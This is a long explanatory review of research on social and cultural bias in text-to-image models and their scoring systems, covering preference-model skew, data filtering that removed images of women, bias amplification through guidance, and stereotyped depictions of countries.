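### Museum pictures and paintings

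Taylor and colleagues then scored 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 reached a score of 6.5, including 72 oil paintings, 60 Japanese woodblock prints and 26 watercolours. None came from the departments for Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. The researchers call this an imperial gaze, meaning that the predictor's scores reflect white, Western tastes.

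The type of object explains much of this result, as the researchers partly acknowledge. None of the museum's 6,887 pictures of medieval art or 30,011 of Greek and Roman art scored 6.5 or higher either, and only one of the 37,709 from European sculpture and decorative arts did. The predictor gives higher scores to flat, realistic images than to photographs of objects, and some departments hold mostly objects. A better test of cultural bias would compare similar types of work from different cultures, such as Persian miniatures and European portraits.

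The predictor's bias toward realism is clearer in WikiArt, a collection of 81,444 mostly Western works. About 12 percent of the cityscapes scored at least 6.5, but none of the 4,968 abstract paintings did. The predictor gave scores that high to 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a French painter of city scenes, and to one of 762 by Picasso.

Taylor and colleagues also argue that the predictor reproduces the male gaze of Western art, which presents women for men to look at. Their evidence for this is weaker. Images with captions that mention women score well, but the captions don't show how the women are portrayed, and only 3 of WikiArt's 1,923 nude paintings scored at least 6.5.

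### Preference models trained on votes

Developers increasingly rely on preference models, which learn from people's choices between pictures made for the same prompt. Chang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling*, train one with a standard formula. If the model gives pictures A and B the scores r_A and r_B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is

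$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

When one picture scores one point higher than another, the predicted chance that a person will choose it is 73 percent. Training adjusts the model so that the pictures people chose score higher than the ones they rejected.

According to *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), developers use such scores to filter training data, fine-tune generators, pick the best of several outputs and compare models. A skew in the votes can therefore affect both how a generator draws people and whether its developers notice the resulting bias.

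Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *From Preferences to Prejudice*, examined two large collections of votes on generated pictures, HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic. White people were the largest group in the preferred pictures, at 43 percent in HPDv2 and 40 percent in Pick-a-Pic. This may partly reflect whom the generators drew, since people could vote only for the pictures they were shown. HPDv2's voters preferred pictures of men for 18 of 26 activities, while Pick-a-Pic's voters preferred pictures of women for 11 of 18. With so few activities, either majority could be due to chance.

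The same team compared two video generators with versions that other developers had tuned using preference models. The original generators were already heavily skewed, and the tuned versions were slightly more so. The share of men rose from about 74 to 76 percent in one pair and from 88 to 92 percent in the other. The chance that two videos would show people of different ethnic groups fell in both pairs, from 5 to 3 percent and from 13 to 11 percent.

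### Attractive faces and higher scores

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) tested whether voters confuse a good picture with a good-looking person. The researchers asked 47 people to rank faces in sets of four, telling them that all the faces were AI-generated, although half were real photographs. They then compared how people ranked the two real photographs in each set, which should not differ much in quality. People tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive, even when asked to judge only image quality. The effect was stronger when the instructions asked for their aesthetic preference.

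Preference models also tend to favour attractive faces. Mannering and colleagues used software to alter 40 features of faces one at a time, such as hair colour, age and attractiveness, and recorded how the scores changed. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score for four of five preference models, reaching 0.68 for HPSv2.1. The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor showed no clear pattern, and its strongest correlation was with blond hair, at 0.37. Aesthetic predictors and preference models can therefore have different biases.

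After the team tuned generators with preference models, the faces they produced became noticeably younger and more female. Optimising for a preference model's score could also override the prompt. When asked for "a photo of an unattractive face", the generator PixArt-α produced faces that averaged 0.15 for attractiveness on a scale from 0 to 1. When the team adjusted the starting noise to raise the score from the preference model HPSv2.1, the average rose to 0.87.

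Abdel Magid and colleagues used the same technique to study ethnicity. They searched for starting noise that would make a generator draw, for instance, an Asian woman when asked only for a doctor. They then adjusted the noise to raise each model's score and used CLIP to label the person in the new picture. When they raised the HPS score, 89.2 percent of the pictures of non-white people changed to show someone labelled white, compared with 76.1 percent for ImageReward and 36.2 percent for CLIP. Most pictures of white people still showed someone labelled white.

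The generators could cause some of this shift, because altering carefully chosen noise may make them revert to depicting white people by default. But when the team adjusted the noise to lower the scores instead, the people in the images were more likely to keep their original ethnicity. The scoring models must therefore cause at least part of the shift.

Optimisation also sexualised women more than men. With prompts for ordinary scenes, such as a person holding a phone, raising the PickScore rating increased the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

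Preference models are also unreliable for rating images of unfamiliar customs. In *CulturalFrames*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) asked people in ten countries to rate pictures of local greetings, ceremonies and family life. HPSv2's scores matched their ratings poorly, and the researchers suggest this is probably because its voters and prompts were not varied enough. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) similarly concludes that preference models overfit to the tastes of dominant annotator groups.

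Choosing more suitable people to judge the images may help. Chang and Chen took pairs of images from CulturalFrames in which people had clearly preferred one. PickScore identified the preferred image 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A model they trained on other CulturalFrames pairs did so 83 percent of the time. The comparison favours their model because it was trained on the same kind of pairs, and they have not yet used it to tune an image generator.

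### How a filter for sexual content removed women

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, published in 2022, describes a filter's side effects in unusual detail. The company trained classifiers to find sexual and violent pictures and set them to miss as few as possible, reasoning that a model can learn new material later but can't easily forget what it has seen. The filters removed about 5 percent of the data, and most of the removed pictures did not break OpenAI's content rules.

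To check the filters' effect, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, and the filtered model produced almost only men. OpenAI suspected two causes: the web may show women in sexual contexts more often than men, and the classifiers may have wrongly flagged harmless pictures of women.

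The captions supported this account. Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have made up about 48 percent of the mentions afterwards. That is a small change compared with the near disappearance of female chief executives. The loss may have been larger among pictures of business people, or the model may have amplified it. OpenAI did not publish counts of the generated pictures, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

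Its remedy was to give some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. A simple classifier estimated whether a picture x came from the unfiltered or the filtered data, and the ratio of the two probabilities set the weight:

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives a picture an 80 percent chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the picture counts as if it appeared four times. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier weak so that it would detect only broad types of picture that filtering had made rarer. A perfect classifier would learn the filter's exact rule and give every surviving picture the same weight, which would correct nothing.

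With the weights applied, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1 percent of their original values, and GLIDE's pictures became much more like those of the unfiltered model. But the method restores only the balance that existed before filtering, which already favoured male chief executives. It also can't bring back a kind of picture that the filter has removed completely.

OpenAI later relaxed the filter. Its *DALL·E 3 System Card* reports that less selective filters for sexual imagery enlarged the training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women.

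The account of DALL·E 2 gives no figures for words such as "gay" or "lesbian". Images captioned with these words could be especially likely to be filtered out, since pornographic websites use some of the words as categories. Even a filter that classified every image correctly could remove a large share of the pictures captioned "lesbian" and leave few examples of lesbian couples in everyday life.

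### Abuse images and other unsafe training data

Developers have strong reasons to filter despite these losses. One is to remove child sexual abuse material, such as the images that led LAION to withdraw LAION-5B. This reason holds regardless of what a model learns from the images, because they are illegal and their circulation harms the children they show.

The case for filtering out legal but unsafe pictures depends partly on whether filtering changes the output. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe pictures. They used a classifier that labels pictures as unsafe for content such as nudity, violence, hate, weapons, self-harm and disasters. They gave each model 1,000 ordinary prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones, written to elicit unsafe pictures. The table gives the results for training sets of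 about 8 million pictures.

| Unsafe training pictures | Unsafe output, ordinary prompts | Unsafe output, adversarial prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

Models trained on more unsafe images produced more unsafe output, but only in response to prompts meant to elicit it. The proportion of unsafe images in the training set mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe images, 20.6 percent of output overall was unsafe when the training set had 8 million images, and 26.2 percent when it had 1 million.

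Even after Friedrich and colleagues removed every training picture that any of four classifiers had flagged, 13.6 percent of the model's output was unsafe. They suggest that the model can assemble unsafe scenes from harmless parts. With the ordinary filtered set, the rate was 16.6 percent, and replacing the text encoder with one trained to ignore unsafe meanings reduced it to 9.6 percent. Later fine-tuning on entirely safe pictures undid much of the benefit of filtering, raising the rate from 16.6 to 25.3 percent.

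Nudity and sexual content in the output rose most consistently with the share of unsafe training data, while hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship to it. This is a stronger argument for strictly filtering explicit pictures than for removing everything that a broad classifier flags. But the explicit pictures that OpenAI's filter removed were disproportionately of women, so a developer who filters such pictures strictly has more reason to check and correct the gender balance of the remaining data.

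Friedrich and colleagues found no measurable loss of image quality, but they did not check whose pictures the filtering removed. They measured quality with a statistical comparison to real photographs, a CLIP score and ImageReward, which tends to score white faces higher. A filter for weapons and disasters could remove many news photographs from the Middle East, including pictures of ordinary residents, without much effect on any of these measures.

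## Whether models copy the bias in their data or exaggerate it

The argument that training data cause stereotyped pictures has four premises:

1. Web pictures and their captions link groups of people with particular jobs, places and traits. Audits of LAION-400M and LAION-5B support this well for gender. They support it less well for ethnicity, which both people and classifiers label inconsistently.
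2. Filters strengthen some of these links. Comparisons of data before and after filtering show losses of women, of captions about gay and transgender people and of pictures from outside the West. The pattern has exceptions, such as the high rate at which a CLIP filter kept pictures of Black people.
3. Models learn which people appear with which words. Their training objective makes this likely, and researchers have tested it by comparing models with their data.
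4. A prompt that leaves out gender or place brings out the most common link. Audits show that models often behave this way, but copying alone would not produce it, because a model that copied its data would also draw the less common cases in proportion.

A model may exaggerate the bias in its training data as well as copy it. Developers can reduce bias copied from the data by changing the data, but to reduce bias the model adds, they may have to change the model or the way it generates images.

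### Comparing generated pictures with training pictures

Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion with its training data for 62 occupations. They wrote four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", and generated 500 pictures per prompt and occupation. For comparison, they sampled 500 LAION pictures whose captions mentioned the occupation. CLIP labelled the perceived gender in both sets. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, the amplification is

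$$A=|G-50|-|T-50|$$

A positive value means the generated pictures are further from an even split. The formula ignores which gender is in the majority, so a change from 40 percent women to 60 percent would count as zero. The researchers therefore left out occupations where the majority changed.

In their example, women make up 25 percent of the engineers in the training pictures and 10 percent of those in the generated pictures. Measured by distance from an even split, the amplification is |10 − 50| − |25 − 50| = 15 points. However, women make up 40 percent of the engineers in training pictures whose captions indicate gender and only 10 percent in the rest. The prompt doesn't indicate gender, and compared with the training pictures whose captions don't either, the amplification is |10 − 50| − |10 − 50| = 0.

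The two groups of captions differ because of markedness, the tendency to mention a trait when it is unexpected. Captions indicated the gender of 68 percent of female mechanics but 30 percent of male ones.

Captions and prompts also differ in what they describe. LAION captions with the word "president" often refer to the head of a company or association, but Stable Diffusion tends to draw a head of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore used a text-comparison model to find, for each occupation, the 500 captions most similar to the prompt. The table shows the average amplification in percentage points for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

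| Training captions used | All four prompts | "A photo of the face of" | "A portrait photo of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any that mention the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Those that don't indicate gender | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Most similar, with no indication of gender | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

Matching the captions to the prompts removes about two-thirds of the apparent amplification. The remaining amplification depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Chance could explain the 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of", but not the 8.72 points for "A portrait photo of". Small changes in a prompt can also reverse which gender appears more often. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. The matched captions may still contain clues to gender, such as clothing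 or activities, that the prompts lack. Seshadri and colleagues also could not isolate the effect of Stable Diffusion's CLIP text encoder, whose training data are not public.

The researchers then removed the mismatch altogether by using the training captions as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure understates the amplification, because many of the captions indicated a gender and the model drew that gender 98 percent of the time. For captions that didn't indicate a gender, amplification was 2.05 points.

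Users type short prompts, so the pictures they get are still more skewed than the training pictures of the same occupations, by the original 12.57 points. But most of this exaggeration seems to come from how captions divide up the pictures. If so, rewriting the captions could reduce the skew without changing the pictures in the dataset.

### Predicting a model's skew from its data

Girrbach and colleagues tested the link between data and models on a much larger set of words, 3,710 in all, for roles, jobs and traits, such as "sailor" and "homeowner". They used their gender labels for LAION-400M to find the share of women in the pictures captioned with each word. They left out pictures that showed both men and women, and words that appeared fewer than 100 times.

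For CLIP, they measured whether each word's vector was closer to pictures of women or to pictures of men. For Stable Diffusion, they generated 742,000 pictures, 100 per word from each of versions 1.1 and 1.4, and counted the women. They then fitted a straight line to predict the model's skew from the skew in the data. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation between words that the line accounts for.

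R² for CLIP was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71, depending on which photographs represented men and women. It was about 0.64 for both versions of Stable Diffusion. The results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not white. The test therefore can't show whether the models learned the link between Middle Eastern people and crime words.

### What a linear fit can show about cause

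R² can be high whether a model copies the bias in its data or exaggerates it. Suppose women appear in 40, 50 and 60 percent of the training pictures for three words, and in 20, 50 and 80 percent of the generated ones. A straight line fits these points perfectly, so R² is 1, yet the model has tripled every departure from an even split. R² would also be 1 if the share of women were 20 percentage points lower in the generated pictures than in the training pictures for every word.

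The fit also does not prove that the data caused the skew. Stable Diffusion learned from subsets of LAION-5B, so the figures for LAION-400M are only a proxy for its training data. The model's text encoder learned from a different web collection that probably contains many of the same associations, so some of the correlation could come from the encoder.

The roughly 30 to 40 percent of variation that the line leaves unexplained doesn't measure amplification either. Part of it must be random error, since the share of women in a sample of 100 pictures can easily differ from the model's true share by several percentage points. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that the rest may reflect amplification, or effects of the data that a straight line between one word and one gender can't capture.

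Still, such a strong correlation across more than 2,000 words would be hard to explain if the data had little influence. Similarly, Ghate and colleagues found that a CLIP model's bias depends more on its dataset than on its design.

### Biased text encoders

Several parts of an image generator can add skew beyond what is in the training data, including the text encoder, the guidance setting and, in some commercial systems, software that rewrites the user's prompt.

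Kuchlous, Li and Wang (2024), in *Bias Begets Bias*, studied the text encoder. Suppose that it gives "nurse" and "woman nurse" almost the same vector. If small changes to the vector have only small effects on the image network, the two prompts must produce almost the same pictures. The researchers prove that

$$\|e(\text{nurse})-e(\text{woman nurse})\|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{L\sqrt{T}}\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{TV}\le\varepsilon$$

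Here e gives the vector for a prompt, L limits how sharply the network's output can change with that vector, and T is the length of the denoising process. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the two prompts in the probability of any kind of picture. If ε is 0.05 and "woman nurse" always produces a woman, then "nurse" can produce a man at most 5 percent of the time. This holds however many male nurses the training pictures show. But Kuchlous and colleagues acknowledge that the vectors would have to be extremely close, so the proof shows that a biased encoder could have this effect but not that existing ones do.

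They also trained a small image generator from scratch on 36,000 synthetic pictures, with equal numbers of men and women among the nurses, philosophers and generic people. The generator used word vectors from an older language model that placed "nurse" closer to "woman" and "philosopher" closer to "man". It drew women in 59.6 percent of its usable pictures of nurses and men in 55.4 percent of its usable pictures of philosophers. Its pictures of a "person" were split almost evenly between men and women.

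The researchers take this as confirmation that biased vectors alone can bias the output, but the samples are small. After they discarded unclear pictures, 109 pictures of nurses and 130 of philosophers remained. Chance could easily explain the result for philosophers, and the result for nurses is only borderline significant.

Biased vectors can also mislead developers who use CLIP to judge how well pictures match a prompt. Kuchlous and colleagues found that a model drawing only male doctors and only female nurses would score over 5 percent higher than one drawing equal numbers of men and women in each job.

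### How guidance reduces variety

Guidance, which pushes a picture towards the prompt and away from pictures in general, helps to explain how a common association can become a near-universal default. In theory, a system with guidance strength w draws picture x for text c with a probability proportional to

$$p(x)\,p(c\mid x)^{w}$$

At a guidance weight of w = 1, the model samples from the distribution it learned for the prompt. Suppose men and women are equally common in pictures overall, but 70 percent of the doctors pictured are men, so the odds of a man are 7 to 3. If gender were the only feature that mattered, guidance would raise these odds to the power of w. The share of men would rise to 84 percent at w = 2 and 93 percent at w = 3.

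The effect in real systems is smaller but still large. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance strengths. With FLUX.2, the share of women in an occupation varied by an average of 15.9 percentage points as the strength went from 1 to 5. The researchers split the total bias into two parts:

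$$Q_w-T=(Q_w-Q_1)+(Q_1-T)$$

Q_w is a group's share of the pictures at guidance strength w, and T is its target share, such as half or its share of the training data. The part in the first bracket comes from guidance, and the part in the second is present without it.

Guidance also exaggerated male majorities more than female ones. Kim and colleagues compared weak and strong guidance for 25 occupations with four prompts each. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the majority for 96.2 percent of prompts about occupations that employ mostly men and 39.6 percent of prompts about those that employ mostly women. In Stable Diffusion 3, the figures were much closer, at 75.0 and 70.8 percent.

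The researchers trace this to the pictures the models associate with a blank prompt, which lean towards women. Because guidance pushes away from these pictures, it tends to push towards men. In FLUX.2, strengthening the guidance left the share of women unchanged only if it was already about 63 percent with weak guidance, and tended to reduce it if it started lower. When the researchers shifted the blank prompt's vector towards "male", this turning point moved to 50 percent and the imbalance shrank. They did not change the training data or retrain the model, so this is good evidence that the generation process itself adds skew.

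The exaggeration doesn't depend on any social stereotype. *How I Met Your Bias* reports an experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which each digit usually appears on a background of a particular colour. The same trained model produced the usual colour less often than it appeared in the training data when guidance was weak, and more often when guidance was strong.

The number of denoising steps also affects gender skew. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the share of generated lawyers who appeared male ranged from 94.9 to 98.7 percent across step counts. Ratings of image quality soon levelled off as steps were added, but the skew kept growing.

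An audit at one setting can therefore misrepresent a model. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that even models with built-in fairness corrections need testing at several guidance strengths. Seshadri and colleagues used a single strength, so guidance could account for some of the 4.35 points they could not explain.

### Indirect associations

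A model can also link two things that rarely appear together. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of pilots. CLIP could associate pilots with men even if a dataset shows equal numbers of male and female pilots, because cockpits look like machines, and machines may appear mostly with men elsewhere in the data.

Researchers at Google DeepMind trained more than 150 CLIP models on original and altered versions of the same web dataset. One altered version had equal numbers of men and women and no correlation between gender and occupation. Another also removed the correlation between gender and objects that might indirectly link it to occupation, such as computers and briefcases.

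Balancing the data weakened the models' association of gender with occupation and their tendency to match unrelated pictures to "man" more than to "woman". This supports the premise that models learn such associations from their data. But the researchers conclude that balancing is not enough to make a model behave fairly.

Indirect associations are a plausible reason, but the experiment does not confirm it. Removing the go-betweens that create them helped with unrelated pictures but made the link between gender and occupation stronger than simple balancing did. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues think their method could not meet so many conditions at once.

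The two kinds of bias also developed differently during training. The general preference for "man" depended mostly on the data a model saw last, even when that data made up only a tenth of its training. The link between gender and occupation changed gradually with the total amount of balanced data, as one would expect if a model learns such associations from many examples.

### Experiments that retrain models on altered data

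The most direct way to test whether data cause a skew is to train the same model on two versions of a dataset. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* to find out whether AI-generated pictures on the web will make later models more biased. They replaced growing shares of the pictures in two captioned datasets with ones from Stable Diffusion, then trained CLIP and captioning models on the altered datasets. Bias did not rise consistently, and on some tasks it fell. They suggest this may be because the generated pictures have flaws such as blurry faces, or because the original pictures were already biased.

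The table compares this experiment with others that changed the training data.

| Experiment | Change to the data | Model trained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Removed sexual and violent pictures | Image generator | Pictures of "a ceo" went from mostly men to almost only men |
| Friedrich and colleagues | Varied the share of unsafe pictures | Image generator | More unsafe training pictures led to more unsafe output |
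| Kuchlous and colleagues | Used equal numbers of men and women | Small image generator | Slight gender skews remained |
| Wang and colleagues | Chose pairs by CLIP score instead of at random | Image-text matching model | The preference for the label "Male" became weaker |
| Alabdulmohsin and colleagues | Balanced gender and occupation | CLIP | Gender bias fell but did not disappear |
| Chen and colleagues | Replaced original pictures with generated ones | CLIP and captioning models | Bias did not rise consistently |

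Only OpenAI's comparison connects filtering to a change in the people an image generator draws. The comparison is a direct test because the two models had the same settings, but OpenAI described the effect for only one prompt. The company also applied its filters for sexual and violent pictures together, so the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. OpenAI's later account of DALL·E 3 points to the sexual-content filter but includes no figures.

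None of these experiments trained an image generator with and without a CLIP, language or aesthetic filter and then compared who appeared in its pictures. The case against those filters therefore rests on separate evidence that they change the data and that models reflect their data. The weaker preference for "Male" in Wang and colleagues' CLIP-filtered model suggests that this inference can fail.

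## How cultures are reduced to a few motifs

A prompt that names a country can leave as many details unspecified as one that names an occupation. "A wedding in India" gives no religion, region, budget or style of dress, so the model has to supply them. If it supplies the same ones every time, each picture may be accurate, but together they may give a very narrow idea of how Indians marry.

### Archetypes, stereotypes and icons

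A cultural archetype is the composite picture of people, clothes, objects and setting that a model keeps producing for a culture or social category. For an Indian wedding, it might be a bride in red and gold sitting under marigolds. Flattening goes further and reduces a varied culture to a few motifs that appear whatever the subject of the prompt. For example, a model flattens India if it also puts marigolds and gold embroidery in its pictures of Indian dentists and bus stops.

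An archetype is a pattern in a model's output, and it often matches a stereotype, which is a belief people hold. But a model could also attach a motif to a country that nobody had linked with it before. A typical example is something common in the world, so rice and lentils may be a typical lunch even if no model ever draws them. An icon is a single famous thing that represents a place to people, such as the Taj Mahal. A model should draw the Taj Mahal when asked for it, but shouldn't put it outside every Indian window.

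Many Hindu brides wear red and gold, so no single picture of one is a mistake. The bias shows only when a hundred pictures of Indian weddings include no Christian bride in white and no couple signing papers in a register office. Pictures of Lagos streets are harder to judge. Yellow minibuses and crowded markets are common there, and a resident might welcome them as accurate local detail. But they could still displace quiet residential streets and office districts, and a viewer who had never been to Lagos would not notice the omission.

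Accuracy, harm and narrowness need separate tests. An image of a Swiss breakfast of bread and cheese in front of an Alpine view probably harms nobody, but it could still be an archetype, since most Swiss people live on the lower land north of the Alps. The Alpine view would become flattening if it also appeared behind every Swiss office and supermarket.

### Counting kinds of scene

Narrowness is the easiest of these to measure. De Rosa Palmini, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation*, did so for prompts about human values, such as "a successful person", and their method would work equally well for countries. They generated 50 pictures per prompt with each of four models. A vision-language model described every picture, and software grouped similar descriptions into kinds of scene. The effective number of scenes is

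$$N=\frac{1}{\sum_c \pi_c^2}$$

where π_c is the share of pictures that show scene c. If 50 pictures of an Indian wedding split evenly between five kinds of ceremony, N is 5. If 46 show one kind and the other four kinds appear once each, N is about 1.2.

The models depicted an average of 3.46 situations per value, compared with 15.20 in an earlier survey in which people listed situations where the same values mattered to them. The comparison is rough because people wrote lists, while the models drew single scenes. But even without that comparison, the images clearly relied heavily on a few situations. For example, 62.8 percent of the pictures of success showed a man in a suit at an office desk.

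A low N for one prompt is evidence of an archetype. To detect flattening, a researcher also has to check whether the same motifs appear in images of different subjects, such as a country's weddings, breakfasts and streets.

### Why one picture may come to stand for a country

Captions are a likely starting point, since people seldom name a place their readers take for granted. Suppose residents of Lagos post 900 photographs of its streets and visitors post 100, and 45 of the residents' captions and 80 of the visitors' name the city. Visitors then took 10 percent of all the photographs but 64 percent of those with "Lagos" in the caption. In countries where residents write in other languages, a filter that favours English captions could increase the visitors' share further.

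Tourists may take a large share of the pictures. Rege, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *CuRe*, cite an estimate that they took about 47 percent of the pictures from under-represented countries in YFCC100M, a large collection of online photographs.

The problem is worse when relevant training pictures are scarce. If few show a Ugandan breakfast, the model has to combine what it has learned about breakfasts with what it has learned about Uganda in general, and it may add thatched huts because it associates them with the country's name. Guidance could then strengthen the motif, because it pushes a picture towards whatever distinguishes images with the prompt's text from other images, and a hut does this better than a tarred road.

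To test whether scarcity in the training data matters, Rege and colleagues built a benchmark of 300 dishes, garments, buildings, artworks, festivals and famous people from 64 countries, and counted how often each name appeared in the captions used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5. For food, clothing, celebrations and people, more common names tended to yield pictures that raters from the relevant country found more convincing. The link was weak for art and architecture, perhaps because many of those names hardly appeared in the captions.

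The researchers also gave the model a rare word, "banku", the name of a Ghanaian dumpling, and it produced a picture of a bank. Adding "Ghana" produced a man. The model drew food only when the prompt also explained that banku is a dumpling, and a Ghanaian rater thought it looked like a generic dumpling.

But scarcity can't be the whole explanation. De Rosa Palmini and colleagues cite research in which diffusion models converged on iconic images of culturally well-known subjects, which are unlikely to be rare in web data. None of the country audits described here retrained a model on more local photographs, so the account of how archetypes form is plausible but untested.

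### Default countries and merged neighbours

To find a model's default country, researchers can leave the country out of the prompt and ask people whether the pictures resemble their surroundings. Basu, Babu and Pruthi did this in 27 countries for *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models* (2023), asking people to rate pictures of ten common things, such as houses, from 1 to 5. They also tried scoring the pictures with CLIP and using the ratings for DALL·E 2 to estimate those for Stable Diffusion, but neither method was accurate enough to replace the raters.

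In *Exposing Blindspots*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested five open models with prompts that named a country and prompts that didn't. They covered China, India, Kenya, South Korea, Nigeria and the United States, and 36 subjects ranging from houses to brides and grooms. Each subject had a traditional version, a modern version and one with no period specified. They converted the pictures into CLIP vectors, grouped similar ones into clusters and measured how similar two countries' distributions across the clusters were.

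Pictures from prompts that named no country were most like the American ones, with an average similarity of 0.892. This was the highest score for any pair, followed by China and South Korea at 0.888 and Kenya and Nigeria at 0.864, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the order means little. The United States was the only Western country in the study, so the default may be Western in general rather than specifically American. Like the American pictures, those from prompts without a country looked more modern than traditional in all five models.

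Some of the similarity between neighbours may be real, and some may arise because CLIP misses differences. But people who know the countries also notice the merging. In *Back to the Communities*, evaluators from Kazakhstan found Uzbek and Russian elements in supposedly Kazakh clothes, and South Koreans found Chinese and Japanese ones in pictures of their country. A German-speaking Swiss evaluator objected to Bavarian lederhosen that the French-speaking Swiss evaluators had accepted, so even a national panel can miss an error about another part of its own country.

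### When the country overrides the subject

Jha, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2024), in *ViSAGe*, studied generated images of people from 135 identity groups. They took stereotypes from existing text collections, kept those that a picture can show, and had annotators mark where they appeared in the images. For almost every group, the images leaned towards the stereotype even when the prompt added a neutral or non-stereotypical description. Because the descriptions varied, this is close to a direct test of flattening. The tendency was stronger for groups from the global south.

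Image generators may also reduce clothing to a few motifs. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Alsudais in which prompts that named a nationality produced images of traditional dress, even for everyday activities.

Rege and colleagues asked about specific things instead of people in general. For each of their 300 items, three people of the relevant nationality rated pictures from three systems, which made 2,700 surveys. The table gives the average ratings for stereotyping and offensiveness on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("a lot").

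| System | Stereotyped, global north | Stereotyped, global south | Offensive, global north | Offensive, global south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 1.65 | 2.02 | 1.35 | 1.61 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 1.75 | 1.91 | 1.29 | 1.36 |
| FLUX.1 | 1.86 | 1.82 | 1.29 | 1.35 |

The ratings are low throughout, probably because a prompt for a particular hat or noodle dish leaves less room for a generic national scene. With the oldest system, pictures of the global south were clearly more stereotyped. With FLUX.1 the gap had vanished, about half because pictures of the south became less stereotyped and half because pictures of the north became more so. Rege and colleagues suggest that when a prompt gives little detail, higher-quality systems may produce more stereotyped pictures.

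One example shows how a survey can give a high score to an image that reduces a culture to a few motifs. For "Hardangerbunad", a Norwegian folk costume, the model drew mountains and a fjord but left out the costume. Raters scored how likely the item in the picture was to be found in Norway. One gave the image 1 out of 5 because it showed no clothing. Another also noticed that the costume was missing, but gave it 5 because the landscape was part of Norwegian heritage.

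### Editing a picture towards a country

A user whose picture shows the wrong country can ask an editing model to correct it. Seo and colleagues tested editing models from the same five families. They told each model five times in a row to change a picture to represent, for instance, a modern house in Kenya. People from the country then compared the original with the versions after one, three and five rounds.

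The human raters' scores fell sharply for most models and countries, while CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a picture matches its prompt, stayed flat or rose slightly. The human scores averaged cultural representation with image quality, so visual damage from repeated editing could explain part of the fall. But a separate measure, based on yes-or-no questions about each picture generated from Wikipedia articles, also fell. Among four pictures, the one this measure scored lowest was also the one the human raters judged worst 83.7 percent of the time. Like CLIPScore, automatic preference scores were unreliable in Nayak and colleagues' CulturalFrames study.

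The team also started from a plain green mannequin and added a local background, text in the local script, food, clothing and traditional accessories, one at a time. The text was often gibberish, and the accessories scored lowest for image quality.

In a third experiment, the researchers asked two models to transform whole pictures into a national style, such as "the Nigerian style". The models often kept the original people and changed the colours or added national symbols. Pictures adapted for countries other than the United States commonly became drawings or paintings, while those adapted for the United States stayed photographic. The American prompts also used the word "style", so the word's tendency to invite drawings or paintings doesn't by itself explain the difference. These results are qualitative, with no count of how often each fault occurred.

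### Pictures that are stereotyped but not demeaning

*Back to the Communities* reports a test in which people judged separately whether pictures were stereotypical and whether they were demeaning, two judgements that audits often combine. The researchers used Google's Gemini to make 312 pictures, three for each of 13 prompts in eight countries. A team member from each country and two or three other people from the same culture judged that country's pictures. They rated nearly three-quarters of the pictures stereotypical, and about half of those demeaning.

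The Swiss group called every picture of Switzerland stereotypical and none demeaning. They explained that the pictures showed an idealised image of the country that Switzerland itself promotes, partly to attract tourists. The pictures of Uganda were similarly narrow, but Ugandan evaluators found 60 percent of them demeaning. Gemini had drawn rural scenes and poor people even for Kampala, the capital, and one evaluator thought such pictures would put visitors off.

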